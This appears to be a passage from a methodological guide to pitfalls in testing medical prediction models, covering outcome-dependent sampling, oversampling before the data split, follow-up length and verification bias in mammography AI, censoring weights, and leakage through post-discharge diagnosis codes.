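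Choosing the last suitable examination can also link the examination date to the label. Healthy women contribute one of their latest mammograms, while cancers are spread over all the years of the data, so a model that recognizes images from newer machines could treat them as a sign of health. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes a similar shortcut that arises when recent examinations have had less time for a diagnosis to appear. In a mammography data set, too little follow-up inflated the AUROC, and extending the follow-up removed the signal from the date alone.

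Requiring test patients to have past visits is legitimate if doctors will use the model only for patients who meet the same requirement. For example, a clinic can count a woman's earlier mammograms before running the model, and the test score then describes women with that many. Requiring future visits is not legitimate, because nobody can check for them when the model runs. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) says developers should define the patient group using data available at the first prediction. Excluding patients who later died breaks this rule, and so does selecting heart patients by diagnosis codes that hospital staff assign after discharge.

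### Predicting at fixed times

The remedy is to choose index times by a rule the clinic could follow without knowing the outcome. In *Deep Learning Model to Predict Serious Infection Among Children*, for example, monitoring starts at admission or when the child first receives a central venous line, a tube into a large vein. The model then makes a prediction every eight hours for the next 48 hours. The eight-hour interval roughly matches shift changes and ward rounds.

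For outpatients, the index time can be every visit or the first visit after a calendar date. Reps and colleagues argue that every prediction problem allows a rule for choosing the index time. A model of disease progression can start at the first diagnosis, and a model of side effects can start when the patient first receives the drug.

In the invented clinic, testing every examination from June 2024 gives one positive, from B, and three negatives, from C, D and E. A is absent because the clinic already knew of A's diagnosis. D's examination took place 15 months before D's diagnosis and counts as a negative, so the test includes one of the difficult examinations that the outcome-dependent rule removed.

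An event such as ordering a blood test can also set the index time, provided doctors will use the model at that moment. Sherman and colleagues tried this for potassium and got an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.829 for predictions every 12 hours. The two figures are for different uses of the model. Doctors tend to order an extra test when they suspect a change, so these patients' results are harder to predict. Once the model is available, doctors may consult it more often than they used to order tests, and then neither figure would quite apply.

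### When a case-control sample is acceptable

Sampling by outcome does little harm if the developers fix the index times first. They can then define all eligible examinations, keep every positive and draw a random sample of the negatives. This saves work when each examination takes a lot of effort to process or label. In their first test, Rakez and colleagues kept all the women with cancer and a random selection of the others. Sampling negatives at random does not change the expected AUROC, but it makes the estimate less precise.

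Sampling the negatives changes the predicted risks, which the developers can correct if they know the sampling share. If they keep one negative in 40 for training, the odds the model learns are 40 times too high. A predicted risk of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Dividing by 40 gives 1 to 120, a risk of about 0.8%. Each sampled negative in the test has to count 40 times when calculating the positive predictive value.

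If only case-control data are available, Yuan and colleagues suggest looking back a random length of time from each diagnosis. The longest look-back plus the period of records examined must cover the whole progression from health to disease. The method therefore works only if the records go back far enough and researchers know roughly how long the disease takes to develop.

Training on a conventional case-control sample can also be acceptable, as the diabetes example shows, but the test should use a cohort and the developers should recalibrate the model. Recalibration cannot fix every problem. For example, rescaling the dementia model's predicted risks would bring their average close to 0.84% but leave its AUROC at 0.560.

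## What happens when earlier or altered examinations are added to the test set?

Instead of choosing one examination per patient, developers can enlarge a test set with more examinations of the same patients, or with copies that software has altered or generated. This practice, called *augmentation*, is routine in training, where more varied examples usually help a model. In a test set, it changes what the score measures and adds no independent patients.

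### Earlier scans as extra positives

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 mammograms from healthy women and 100 taken shortly before a cancer diagnosis, and the model's AUROC is 0.92. The developers add one earlier mammogram from each of the 100 women with cancer, label it positive because cancer followed, and keep the same negatives. The AUROC is 0.70 when the earlier scans are the only positives.

The AUROC of the enlarged set follows from counting pairs. The 100 late scans form 100,000 pairs with the negatives, and the model orders 92,000 of them correctly. The 100 earlier scans form another 100,000 pairs, with 70,000 correct. The total is 162,000 out of 200,000, or 0.81. In general, if the negatives stay fixed,

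AUROC = (*n*₁*A*₁ + *n*₂*A*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

where *n*₁ is the number of positives in the first time band before diagnosis, *A*₁ is their AUROC against the negatives, and so on for the other bands. The pooled score is a weighted mean, and the weights depend on which scans the developers collected. With three earlier scans per woman instead of one, also at 0.70, the same model would score 0.755.

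A pooled score is meaningful when the mix of scans matches the clinic's. If developers test every visit in a given year and count a scan as positive when a diagnosis follows within two years, the proportions of early and late positives come from the screening programme. Those proportions become arbitrary if developers add whatever old scans the archive holds. Adding scans from up to two years before diagnosis also means that negative scans need two years of follow-up without a diagnosis.

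The enlarged set has 200 positive scans but only 100 independent cases. Two scans of one woman share her breast density and often the same early lesion, so a confidence interval that treats them as separate cases will usually be too narrow.

### Mammography scores by time to diagnosis

In *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis*, Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2019) scored a cancer-detection network separately for several time windows, using the same negatives each time. The network in this preprint is out of date, but the results illustrate the formula well. The last row of the table applies the formula to the published figures.

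| Time from scan to diagnosis | UK cancers | UK AUROC | Oregon cancers | Oregon AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 1,217 | 0.959 | 249 | 0.931 |
| 0–12 months | 1,256 | 0.954 | 295 | 0.907 |
| 12–24 months | 68 | 0.729 | 232 | 0.763 |
| 0–24 months, pooled | 1,324 | 0.942 | 527 | 0.844 |

In the pooled row, the network performs much better in the UK than in Oregon, mostly because the UK data contain very few early scans. On early scans alone, it did slightly better in Oregon, though the difference could be due to chance.

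Overlapping windows can also hide a decline in AUROC. The 0–12 month window includes the 0–3 month cancers, which make up most of it. The Oregon figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.78 for the 46 cancers that the longer window added, close to the 0.763 for scans a year or more before diagnosis. Separate bands, such as 0–3, 3–12 and 12–24 months, would have shown this.

In a second experiment, Lotter and colleagues tested the network on two sets of scans from the same women. Its AUROC was 0.945 on 131 scans from the three months before diagnosis and 0.765 on 120 scans from one to two years before those, which doctors had read as normal at the time. Five radiologists also did worse on the earlier scans, and their average sensitivity fell from 82% to 56%. Pooling the two sets would give the network an AUROC of 0.86, with 251 positive scans from 131 women.

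The time band also affects how models compare. Three rival networks had AUROCs of 0.895, 0.858 and 0.841 on the later scans, but all scored 0.701 or 0.702 on the earlier ones. These results would give a hospital a reason to prefer the first network for finding visible cancers, but not for early warning.

The same arithmetic applies to the negatives. When Lotter and colleagues added women whose biopsies had turned out benign, the UK AUROC for scans 12 to 24 months before diagnosis fell from 0.729 to 0.700. These women made up about a tenth of the negatives, so the fall implies that the network ranked a future cancer above a benign biopsy case a little over 40% of the time. This is worse than chance but understandable, since a benign lump is visible and a future cancer often isn't.

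Larger and more recent data show the same steep change with time. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (2024), Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues applied a commercial detection model to 116,495 Norwegian women who had attended three screening rounds, two years apart. Screening found 1,265 cancers at the third round. Another 342 were *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings, here within two years after a negative third round.

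| Screening round | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The formula reproduces the last column: (1,265 × 0.97 + 342 × 0.78) / 1,607 = 0.93. Pooling all three rounds would give roughly 0.76, since the healthy women's scores hardly changed between rounds. The test set would then have 4,821 positive scans from the same 1,607 women with cancer. The fall is steeper at a threshold a clinic might use. If the model flagged the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, it would flag 53% of the cancers at the third round, 9% at the second and 5% at the first.

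The early figures may be slightly too high because of a mild case of choosing examinations by outcome. Women with cancer contributed their last three examinations and healthy women their first three, so the women with cancer were about two years older at the first round.

How a cancer was detected can matter as much as the time to diagnosis. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of *Transpara*, another commercial model for reading mammograms, on 117,709 examinations. The newer version raised the AUROC for 737 screen-detected cancers from 0.949 to 0.976. With 200 interval cancers included, the AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Solving the weighted-average formula for the interval cancers alone gives about 0.76 for the old version and 0.75 for the new one. All of the gain therefore came from the screen-detected cancers,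 which radiologists had already found at that screening.

A high score on an early scan does not necessarily mean that the model has found the beginnings of the tumour. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* examined 61 Norwegian women whose two scans before diagnosis were both in the top 10% of risk scores from at least one of two models. Four years before diagnosis, the models' markings matched the place of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of cases. In the other 40% or so, the models may have responded to something else associated with higher risk, such as dense tissue. Radiologists who knew the outcome still classified 89% of these women's early scans as negative or as showing only non-specific signs.

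### Does a risk model predict when cancer occurs?

If the test set includes scans with visible tumours, a risk model's score partly measures how well it detects them, as in the study by Rakez and colleagues. Developers therefore often remove the scans closest to diagnosis.

Studies exclude scans taken close to diagnosis in different ways. Zhou, Arefan and colleagues (2025), in *STA-Risk*, excluded women diagnosed within six months of the current scan, to reduce bias from early signs of cancer. Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, removed scans from the calendar year of the diagnosis. This rule is less reliable because it keeps a December scan followed by a diagnosis in January, but drops a January scan followed by a diagnosis that November.

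Both rules depend on the outcome, so a clinic can't apply them on the day of the examination. The closest practical rule is to run the risk model only on women whom the radiologists do not recall. Some of these women will still be diagnosed within six months, and they should be included in the test. Results for the nearest band can be reported separately so that these women don't dominate the score.

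Krasnova and colleagues then asked whether risk models that give a separate probability for each of the next five years can predict which cancers will come first. They retrained two recent models, LMV-Net and OA-BreaCR, on Swedish screening data without the same-year diagnoses. LMV-Net reached a *C-index* of 0.75 and OA-BreaCR reached 0.69. The C-index resembles AUROC but takes time into account. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the woman diagnosed earlier had the higher predicted risk.

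These scores barely measure how well a model predicts when a cancer will appear. Suppose a model gives one woman a cumulative risk of 1% after one year, rising evenly to 5% after five years, and gives another double those figures. If every woman's curve has the same shape, the women rank in the same order in all five years. Each yearly AUROC is then the AUROC of a single risk number, and the model can score 0.75 at every horizon without any information about timing. The C-index also compares women with cancer to one another, but the test data had 188 scans followed by cancer and 7,210 not followed by cancer, so at most 1.3% of the pairs it compares could involve two cancers.

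When Krasnova and colleagues used only pairs of cancers diagnosed in different years, LMV-Net put 51% of the pairs in the right order and OA-BreaCR 55%. Both confidence intervals included 50%, the level expected by chance. Always predicting "year 3" gave an average error of 1.20 years, compared with about 1.5 years for each model. The researchers' own model, trained separately on timing, ordered 58% of the pairs correctly, with a C-index almost the same as LMV-Net's. These figures come from one data set, with only 124 women with cancer in the test. A good AUROC in every time band shows that a model can identify women at risk at each interval before diagnosis, but not that it can tell those intervals apart.

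### Copies made before the split

Many medical data sets contain few positives, and developers often add artificial ones so that the model does not learn to ignore them. The usual method is SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). It picks a real positive *x*ᵢ and a similar positive *x*ⱼ, and creates a new one between them:

*x*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *x*ᵢ + *λ*(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. If two positive patients have potassium levels of 3.0 and 3.4, a *λ* of 0.25 gives an artificial patient with a level of 3.1.

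Adding artificial positives does not harm the test if developers split the data first and add them only to the training set. If they add them before the split, an artificial record made from a test patient can end up in the training set. Other artificial records end up in the test set, with values between those of real patients in the training set. The model is then tested on positives that nearly match its training records.

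Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed the effect on 10,000 records of five random numbers, with a random 10% labelled positive. The AUROC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before. Balancing the classes in such data takes about 8,000 artificial positives, so applying SMOTE before the split would make roughly eight in nine positives in the test set artificial.

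Vandewiele and colleagues then looked at research on preterm birth that uses a public set of recordings of electrical activity in the womb. The set has 300 recordings from 300 women, 38 of whom gave birth early. Of 24 machine-learning studies on these data, 11 appeared to have added artificial positives before the split, and only three used a sound method. The team rebuilt all 11 methods and came close to the published scores only when they added the artificial positives before the split. The table shows the AUROC for five of these methods.

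| Classifier | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |
| Support vector machine | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| AdaBoost | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |

Across the 11 methods, the correct procedure gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Oversampling after the split raised AUROC a little, by 0.016 to 0.112 compared with no oversampling, but several models started below 0.5, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance.

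A patient-level split would not have prevented this error, because every woman had a single recording and a random split was already a patient-level split. An artificial record blends two women's data, and no patient number links it to either of them. The only safe order is to split the real patients before creating any artificial records. For altered copies of a single image, such as rotated or brightened versions, Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping each original and everything derived from it on the same side of the split. They also suggest looking for test records that almost perfectly match a training record, as a warning sign.

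Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, drew 300 applications of SMOTE at random and estimated that 37% of applications still make the mistake of resampling the whole data set before splitting it. They also found evidence that resampling harms calibration even when developers do it correctly. Oversampling the test set also makes positives far too common, which inflates the positive predictive value.

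Flexible models gain most from the leak, as they do when the same patients are in training and test data. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, the researchers cut social media posts into pieces and oversampled them either before or after the split. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.960 when these steps came before the split, which causes the leak, and 0.670 when they came after. The score for logistic regression fell only from 0.686 to 0.658. The researchers moved both steps together, so the results don't separate their effects.

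Altered copies have a legitimate use at test time. Lotter and colleagues ran their network on each mammogram and its mirror image, then averaged the two scores. Each woman still counted once, and a clinic could average scores the same way.

### Repeated frames in capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures of the gut. Neighbouring pictures are often almost identical, so this field is especially prone to having near-copies in both the training and test sets. Helal, Regala and Rahman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, reviewed 15 studies with a median single-frame accuracy of 98.5%. None reported keeping each patient's images on one side of the split, and four had made altered copies of their images before splitting them.

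One of those four expanded 226 images about 21-fold before five-fold cross-validation and reported an accuracy of 98.2%. With that many versions of each image and random folds, practically every test image has another version in the training data. The three lowest accuracies among the other studies that classified frames with real clinical or independent data were 90.6%, 93% and 93.4%. These studies differ in many ways, so the gap in accuracy does not measure the effect of the copies.

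Unintended copies can also end up on both sides of a split. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReuScope*, audited the data of Capsule Vision 2024, a public competition that merged images from four sources and split them at random. They found 216 groups of identical files with members in both the training and the validation data. A search by file name would have missed 45 of the groups. In 177 groups, the training and validation copies had no label in common.

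All 41 videos in Kvasir-Capsule, the largest source, had frames in both the training and validation sets, and the nearest training frame to a validation frame was typically the next one in the video. A search for duplicates would have missed this overlap because no files were identical across the split.

When Choi and colleagues deleted this source from the training data, average sensitivity over the ten classes fell from 82.5% to 61.2%. This fall does not measure the inflation alone, because the deletion removed most of the useful examples as well as the leakage. The model's sensitivity for ulcers fell from 98% to 10%. On validation images from the other sources, the smaller training set gave a slightly better result, 75.9% against 74.5%.

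A narrower experiment compared removing only the close neighbours of certain validation frames from training with removing equally many distant frames. The model's confidence in the right answer fell by about a third of a percentage point more on those validation frames than on comparable ones, and its accuracy did not measurably change. Other frames from the same videos stayed in training, so the experiment does not show that sharing videos between training and validation is harmless. On the competition's official test, which used separate images from one of the four sources, models trained with the same recipe reached only 27% to 28%. Some of that gap may come from the different images and mix of classes.

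### Pairs of scans in reverse order

Some models compare two scans of one patient and report whether a finding has improved, stayed stable or worsened. Developers can make a second test item from such a pair without collecting new scans by swapping the two images, so that "improved" becomes "worsened". Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used swapped pairs in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* to check whether models respond to the order of the images.

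They scored each model on the original pairs, on the swapped pairs, and on the average of its predictions in both directions. They also measured the share of pairs it got right in both directions. The table compares a baseline with a version also trained on swapped pairs. Accuracies are averaged over the three answers and five findings, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33%.

| Test | Baseline | Also trained on swapped pairs |
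|---|---|---|
| Original order | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Swapped order | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Predictions averaged | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| Right in both orders | 39.5% | 57.4% |

Swapping the two images lowered the baseline's score by eight points. A model that compared them equally well in either order should lose little, so the baseline probably relied partly on other cues, such as how ill the patient looked in the second image.

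In the last row, a model that ignores the order of the examinations can't exceed 33%, because it gives the same answer both ways and so can be right in both only for stable pairs. Random guessing gives 11%. BioViL-T, an older model with no training on this task, was right in both orders only 11.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, although its score of 37.4% in the original order could suggest a weak ability.

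The training rewarded the consistency that improved in the last row, so the three-point gain in the original order is better evidence that the model became more useful. In one comparison, the last step of that training raised consistency from 53.1% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy in the original order from 65.2% to 64.1%.

Swapping the order of two examinations does not add a new patient, and the swapped pair may show a change that never happens. Ko and colleagues note that recovery does not always mirror worsening; for example, scarring and the after-effects of surgery do not reverse. If a chest drain was inserted between two scans, the swapped pair would show the drain being removed while the lung got worse. Adding swapped pairs also makes "improved" and "worsened" equally common, whatever their shares in the hospital. Accuracy in the original order should therefore remain the main result,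 with the swapped pairs as a separate check.

Swapping works only for labels that describe the change between two scans. If the label is a diagnosis within the next 12 months, the swapped pair has no correct answer. Reversing A's examinations of June 2022 and June 2023 would present the older one as current, although the index time and the label belong to the newer one.

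## How do later examinations decide the labels and who is counted?

A mammogram alone rarely confirms cancer and never rules it out. A biopsy can settle the question, but few women have one. For the others, developers base the label on what happened afterwards, such as a diagnosis in a cancer register, a clear scan two years later, or no further record. Using later events to set the label is not leakage as long as the model never receives them as input. But the rules for interpreting those events determine which examinations count as positive and which are excluded from the test.

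### How long to wait for a diagnosis

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial AI systems on Swedish screening mammograms from 2008 to 2019. Their VAIB dataset includes 7,790 examinations of 6,028 women with breast cancer and 38,509 examinations of 27,422 women without it. The diagnoses came from a national register, which also covers women who move to another part of Sweden.

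The researchers counted an examination as positive if a diagnosis followed within a set period, and they tested periods of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. At a specificity of 93%, the sensitivity of the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms fell from 93% at 12 months to 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months. The radiologists did better than all three AI systems at 12 and 24 months, but about as well at 36 months.

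The radiologists' decisions were the same in all four calculations, and only the labels changed. Suppose 100 women are diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening, and the radiologists had recalled 93 of them for further tests. Another 100 are diagnosed in the following two years, and the radiologists had recalled 15 of these at the original screening. Sensitivity is 93% with one year of follow-up and 108 out of 200, or 54%, with three years.

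Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up that does not favour radiologists, because the AI and the radiologists perform equally well at that length. This reasoning is weak, since a better AI system would have matched the radiologists at a shorter follow-up, and a worse one at a longer follow-up. A stronger argument for 36 months is that these women attended screening about every two years. By then, most have had another screening, which gave a second chance to detect any tumour that the radiologists overlooked.

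The same effect appears in British data, where the interval between screenings is longer, at three years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 women and followed them for 39 months. The table shows the system's sensitivity at a fixed threshold as the definition of a positive widens. The middle figure combines the published results for screen-detected and interval cancers.

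| Cancers that count as positive | Number | Sensitivity of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the screening itself | 876 | 91% |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | 73% |
| Also cancers found at the next screening | 2,001 | 54% |

With the widest definition, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 44%, at a slightly higher specificity than the AI system. The system's sensitivity of 54% might look poor next to a figure of 90% from another study, but the difference could come entirely from the labels. Of six studies in the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two counted only cancers found at screening, one added interval cancers over 12 months, and three added them over 24 months.

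Two scores are comparable only if the length of follow-up is the same. Kelly and colleagues also ran their system on current patients, whom they could follow for only three months, so they rescored the older data with three-month labels before comparing the two phases.

### Whose suspicions lead to a biopsy

Short follow-up favours radiologists because their own decisions determine which cancers are diagnosed in that time. If they recall a woman with a tumour, she has more scans and a biopsy and is diagnosed within weeks. If they miss a similar tumour in another woman, it may not be found until it appears as a lump a year later or is detected at her next screening. If an AI system had flagged her original mammogram, a test with short follow-up would count the flag as a false positive. This is *verification bias*, which arises when the result of one test influences who receives the definitive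 test.

Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, compared a commercial AI system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram in 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark. A second radiologist had also read each mammogram, and a third decided when the two disagreed. The researchers set the AI system's threshold to match the first readers' specificity of 97.7%.

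| Cancers | Number | Found by first reader | Found by AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at the screening | 1,475 | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval cancers, within 24 months | 558 | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 2,033 | 63.5% | 62.6% |

The first row favours the radiologists because it includes a cancer only if they recalled the woman, so it never includes a tumour they overlooked. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the first reader's sensitivity was 31.5% and the AI system's was 35.1%. The AI system is therefore 6.5 percentage points behind the first reader, about level or 3.6 points ahead, depending on which cancers are counted.

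Kühl and colleagues suggest that the longest follow-up may come closest to the truth, since it leaves more time for a diagnosis to confirm an AI system's flag. It also counts cancers that did not exist at the time of the mammogram, which the system may flag because of dense tissue or another sign of risk.

Kelly and colleagues checked where their system had placed its marks. It flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of those found at the next screening. The mark was in the correct breast for 88% and 86% of these flagged cancers, respectively, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It was on the later tumour for only 58% and 53%. Much, but not all, of the system's advantage on later cancers therefore seems to be real early detection.

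The same bias affects tests on other organs. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a study of MRI scans, 46% of the patients had no biopsy, and the biopsies targeted only lesions that radiologists had identified. The researchers acknowledge that the labels probably miss some cancers, so they emphasize the comparison between AI and radiologists over the absolute scores. But the bias can also affect this comparison, because if only the AI marks a cancer, nobody biopsies that spot and the correct mark counts as an error.

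A cancer register includes cancers that come to light later, which many studies miss, but it does not remove verification bias because it lists only the cancers that someone found. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) review 13 studies that added AI to breast screening and name verification bias as the main limitation of the reference standards. They report that only seven studies linked women with negative screenings to a cancer register, which is inconsistent with their statement elsewhere that 11 studies included interval cancers. To remove the bias at its source, a study has to offer further tests to women whom only the AI system flags.

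### People who do not come back

Without a register, developers can use a later examination to confirm that an earlier one was negative. If a woman's scan is clear in 2022 and again in 2024, she almost certainly had no visible cancer in 2022. This is better evidence than finding no diagnosis in one hospital's records, because she might have been diagnosed elsewhere. But the rule excludes everyone without a second scan.

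Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, applied such a rule at a New York hospital network. If a woman had no biopsy, her normal or benign scan entered the test set only if she had another normal or benign scan 6 to 24 months later and no cancer diagnosis within 15 months. Scans rated "probably benign" had to meet a similar condition with a longer follow-up. The training data had no such filter.

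The filter removed about half of the test patients. The researchers had assigned 60% of patients to training and 30% to the test set. The training set has 101,493 patients, so the test set should have had about 50,000, but it has 25,003. A biopsy accompanied 18.6% of the remaining test examinations, compared with 10.0% in the data set as a whole, and 7.4% of the remaining test patients were under 40, compared with 12.7%.

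The AUROC was 0.976 on this test set and 0.940 among breasts that had a biopsy, whose labels do not depend on a return visit. A radiologist had found something suspicious in nearly all the biopsied breasts, which makes them harder to classify, so the lower figure is not the "true" AUROC. A hospital that ran the model on every scan would see a different mix of breasts from either group.

Shen and colleagues also excluded cancers when the radiologist had rated the scan normal or benign. They reasoned that the tumour was typically not in the ultrasound images, which cover only part of the breast. This exclusion is sensible for testing how well a model detects visible tumours, but it also removes any visible tumour that the radiologist overlooked, so the test can't show whether the model would have found it.

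A rule that requires only healthy patients to return also raises the share of positive cases in the test set. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is tested on scans from 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer. It flags 8 women with cancer and 99 without, so its positive predictive value is 7.5%. If 30% of the healthy women never return, 693 remain in the test set and the model flags 69 of them. The positive predictive value rises to 10.4%. If the missing women are easier or harder to classify than the healthy women who return, specificity and AUROC will change too.

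Kelly and colleagues limited the effect on the share of positives by replacing each woman who had no follow-up with one of the same age who did, also matching on whether it was her first screening. They exempted the oldest women, who were about to leave the programme. Replacement preserves the numbers and ages, but the researchers concede that it may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. This matters because one aim of the study was to check whether the system worked equally well for different social groups. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study that reviewed cancer-free women with high AI scores, was even stricter and required two later negative screenings. This makes the negative labels very reliable but limits them to women who kept attending.

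The Danish study by Kühl and colleagues avoided this problem by taking outcomes from national registers, so a woman who skipped her next screening could still count as negative. It excluded 8.3% of all screenings, mostly for technical reasons, and at most 2.5% for missing data or follow-up. Using registers is therefore the better design where they exist, although developers should check that they are complete. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases had missed some interval cancers, and they added known cases until each screening service's rate matched the officially reported one.

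Some studies keep patients who do not return and label them negative. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, predicted whether patients with type 2 diabetes would return to a hospital in Xinjiang, China. Only a return to the same hospital counted, so a patient admitted elsewhere a week later was labeled negative. Keeping patients without follow-up as negatives makes the test group more representative than excluding them would, but it makes some labels wrong.

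### When the records end too soon

Labels can be unresolved at the end of the data as well as at the training cut, and those at the end affect the scores directly. In the invented clinic, D's June 2025 examination is already labelled positive, but the labels for C's and E's examinations that month will remain unresolved until June 2026. The developers have three simple options.

| Treatment of the June 2025 examinations | Positives in June 2025 | Positives in the whole test period |
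|---|---|---|
| Keep settled labels only | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 |
| Count C and E as negative | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| End the test period in 2024 | none scored | 1 of 4 |

Keeping only the settled labels leaves only positives among the people examined in June 2025. Counting C and E as negative will be wrong if either is diagnosed by June 2026. Ending the test period in 2024 treats positives and negatives alike but discards the newest data. Schurz and colleagues chose this option. Their register data ended in April 2022, so they dropped all examinations after April 2019, and they list the loss of recent mammograms as a limitation.

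Keeping recent positives without recent negatives can also distort a model's threshold. Schurz and colleagues tested an extreme version of this mismatch by combining healthy women from 2008–2012 with cancers from 2015–2019. The AUROC of all three AI systems fell, mainly because the mammography machines and their software had changed between the two periods. The researchers then used these data to set each system's threshold so that it found as many cancers as the radiologists did. On representative data, those thresholds produced 87% to 130% more false positives than the correct ones.

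A milder version of the asymmetry occurs in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* by Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026). Their model estimates, at each visit to a Dutch heart clinic, the risk of death or an unplanned cardiac admission within two years. They kept every visit that led to such an event, however recent, because its label was certain. They kept visits without an event only if there were at least 550 days of follow-up. They chose 550 days rather than the full two years (730 days) to avoid discarding many recent visits, most of them without events.

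They tested this choice by requiring the full 730 days for visits without an event. The number of visits fell from 199,961 to 193,200, and the AUROC was practically the same (0.769 and 0.768). This is expected, because only 6,761 visits had between 550 and 730 days of follow-up, and the published event rates suggest that perhaps one or two hundred of them had the wrong label. However, this does not test the asymmetry, because the stricter version also kept recent events regardless of follow-up. In both versions, a visit from the last 18 months of the data could enter only as a positive. Applying one cut-off date to all visits would have avoided this.

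Li and Jiang set aside 2,007 patients admitted between January and July 2024 as a later test set. Because follow-up ended in July 2024, they used this set for readmission within 30 or 60 days but not within a year. Patients admitted in July 2024, however, could not complete even 30 days of follow-up. The one-year model's data have the same problem. They include patients admitted up to December 2023, and those admitted in the last five months of that year had less than a year of follow-up, so some of their negative labels may be wrong.

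### Weighting the examinations that remain

An examination is *censored* if its follow-up ends before the outcome is known. Developers can avoid guessing the missing labels by giving more weight to examinations that stayed under observation, so that these also represent the censored ones. This method is called *inverse probability of censoring weighting*.

The invented clinic has seven examinations in the test period. D's examination of June 2025 led to a diagnosis after three months, before any follow-up had ended, so it counts once. The other six were still without a diagnosis at six months, when the records of two of them (C's and E's of June 2025) ended and the other four stayed under observation. The chance of staying under observation was therefore four in six, so each of those four counts 6/4 = 1.5 times. The weights add up to 1 + 4 × 1.5 = 7, the original number of examinations.

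The two positive examinations are D's, which counts once, and B's of June 2024, which counts 1.5 times. Together they make up 2.5 of the total weight of 7, or 36%. This is lower than the 40% from settled labels alone and higher than the 29% from counting C and E as negative. The same weights can be used for other measures. For the AUROC, each pair of a positive and a negative examination is weighted by the product of the two examinations' weights.

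The method assumes that censored examinations resemble those that stayed under observation. This is doubtful if people stop coming because they are too ill to travel, or because they feel well. Developers can calculate the weights separately for groups, such as older and younger patients, but only by characteristics in the records.

The assumption is also a problem at the end of a data set. Only older examinations have complete follow-up, so weighting uses patients from 2024 to represent those missing from 2025. If the clinic bought a new scanner in 2025, the test would contain no negative images from it, and weighting could not show how many false alarms the model raises on such images. Weighting is more suitable for patients who drop out at various times during the test period. For the final months, ending the test period early or waiting until the labels are complete is usually safer.

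## How can a model receive information it would not have in the clinic?

Even when the data are split by patient and by date, the file for a test examination can contain facts that nobody knew at the index time. A model can also pick up such facts while training on a hospital's archive or looking up similar records during the test.

### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals summarize each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. Staff can enter codes during the stay but finalize them only after the patient has left. Someone admitted with unexplained abdominal pain may turn out to have appendicitis, then develop septic shock and die of a cardiac arrest. The final record includes codes for all of these conditions, although only the abdominal pain was known on the first day.

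Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well diagnostic codes alone predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, 8,417 of which ended in death. They divided the admissions by date into training, tuning and test sets, and removed patients from the tuning and test sets if they also had admissions in the training set. The models received no vital signs, blood tests or drugs. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. All three did better than published models that had much more information about the same patients.

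Splitting the data by patient and date did not prevent this leak, because it was in the inputs. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A brain death code effectively records the outcome, and palliative care often means that doctors already expect the patient to die.

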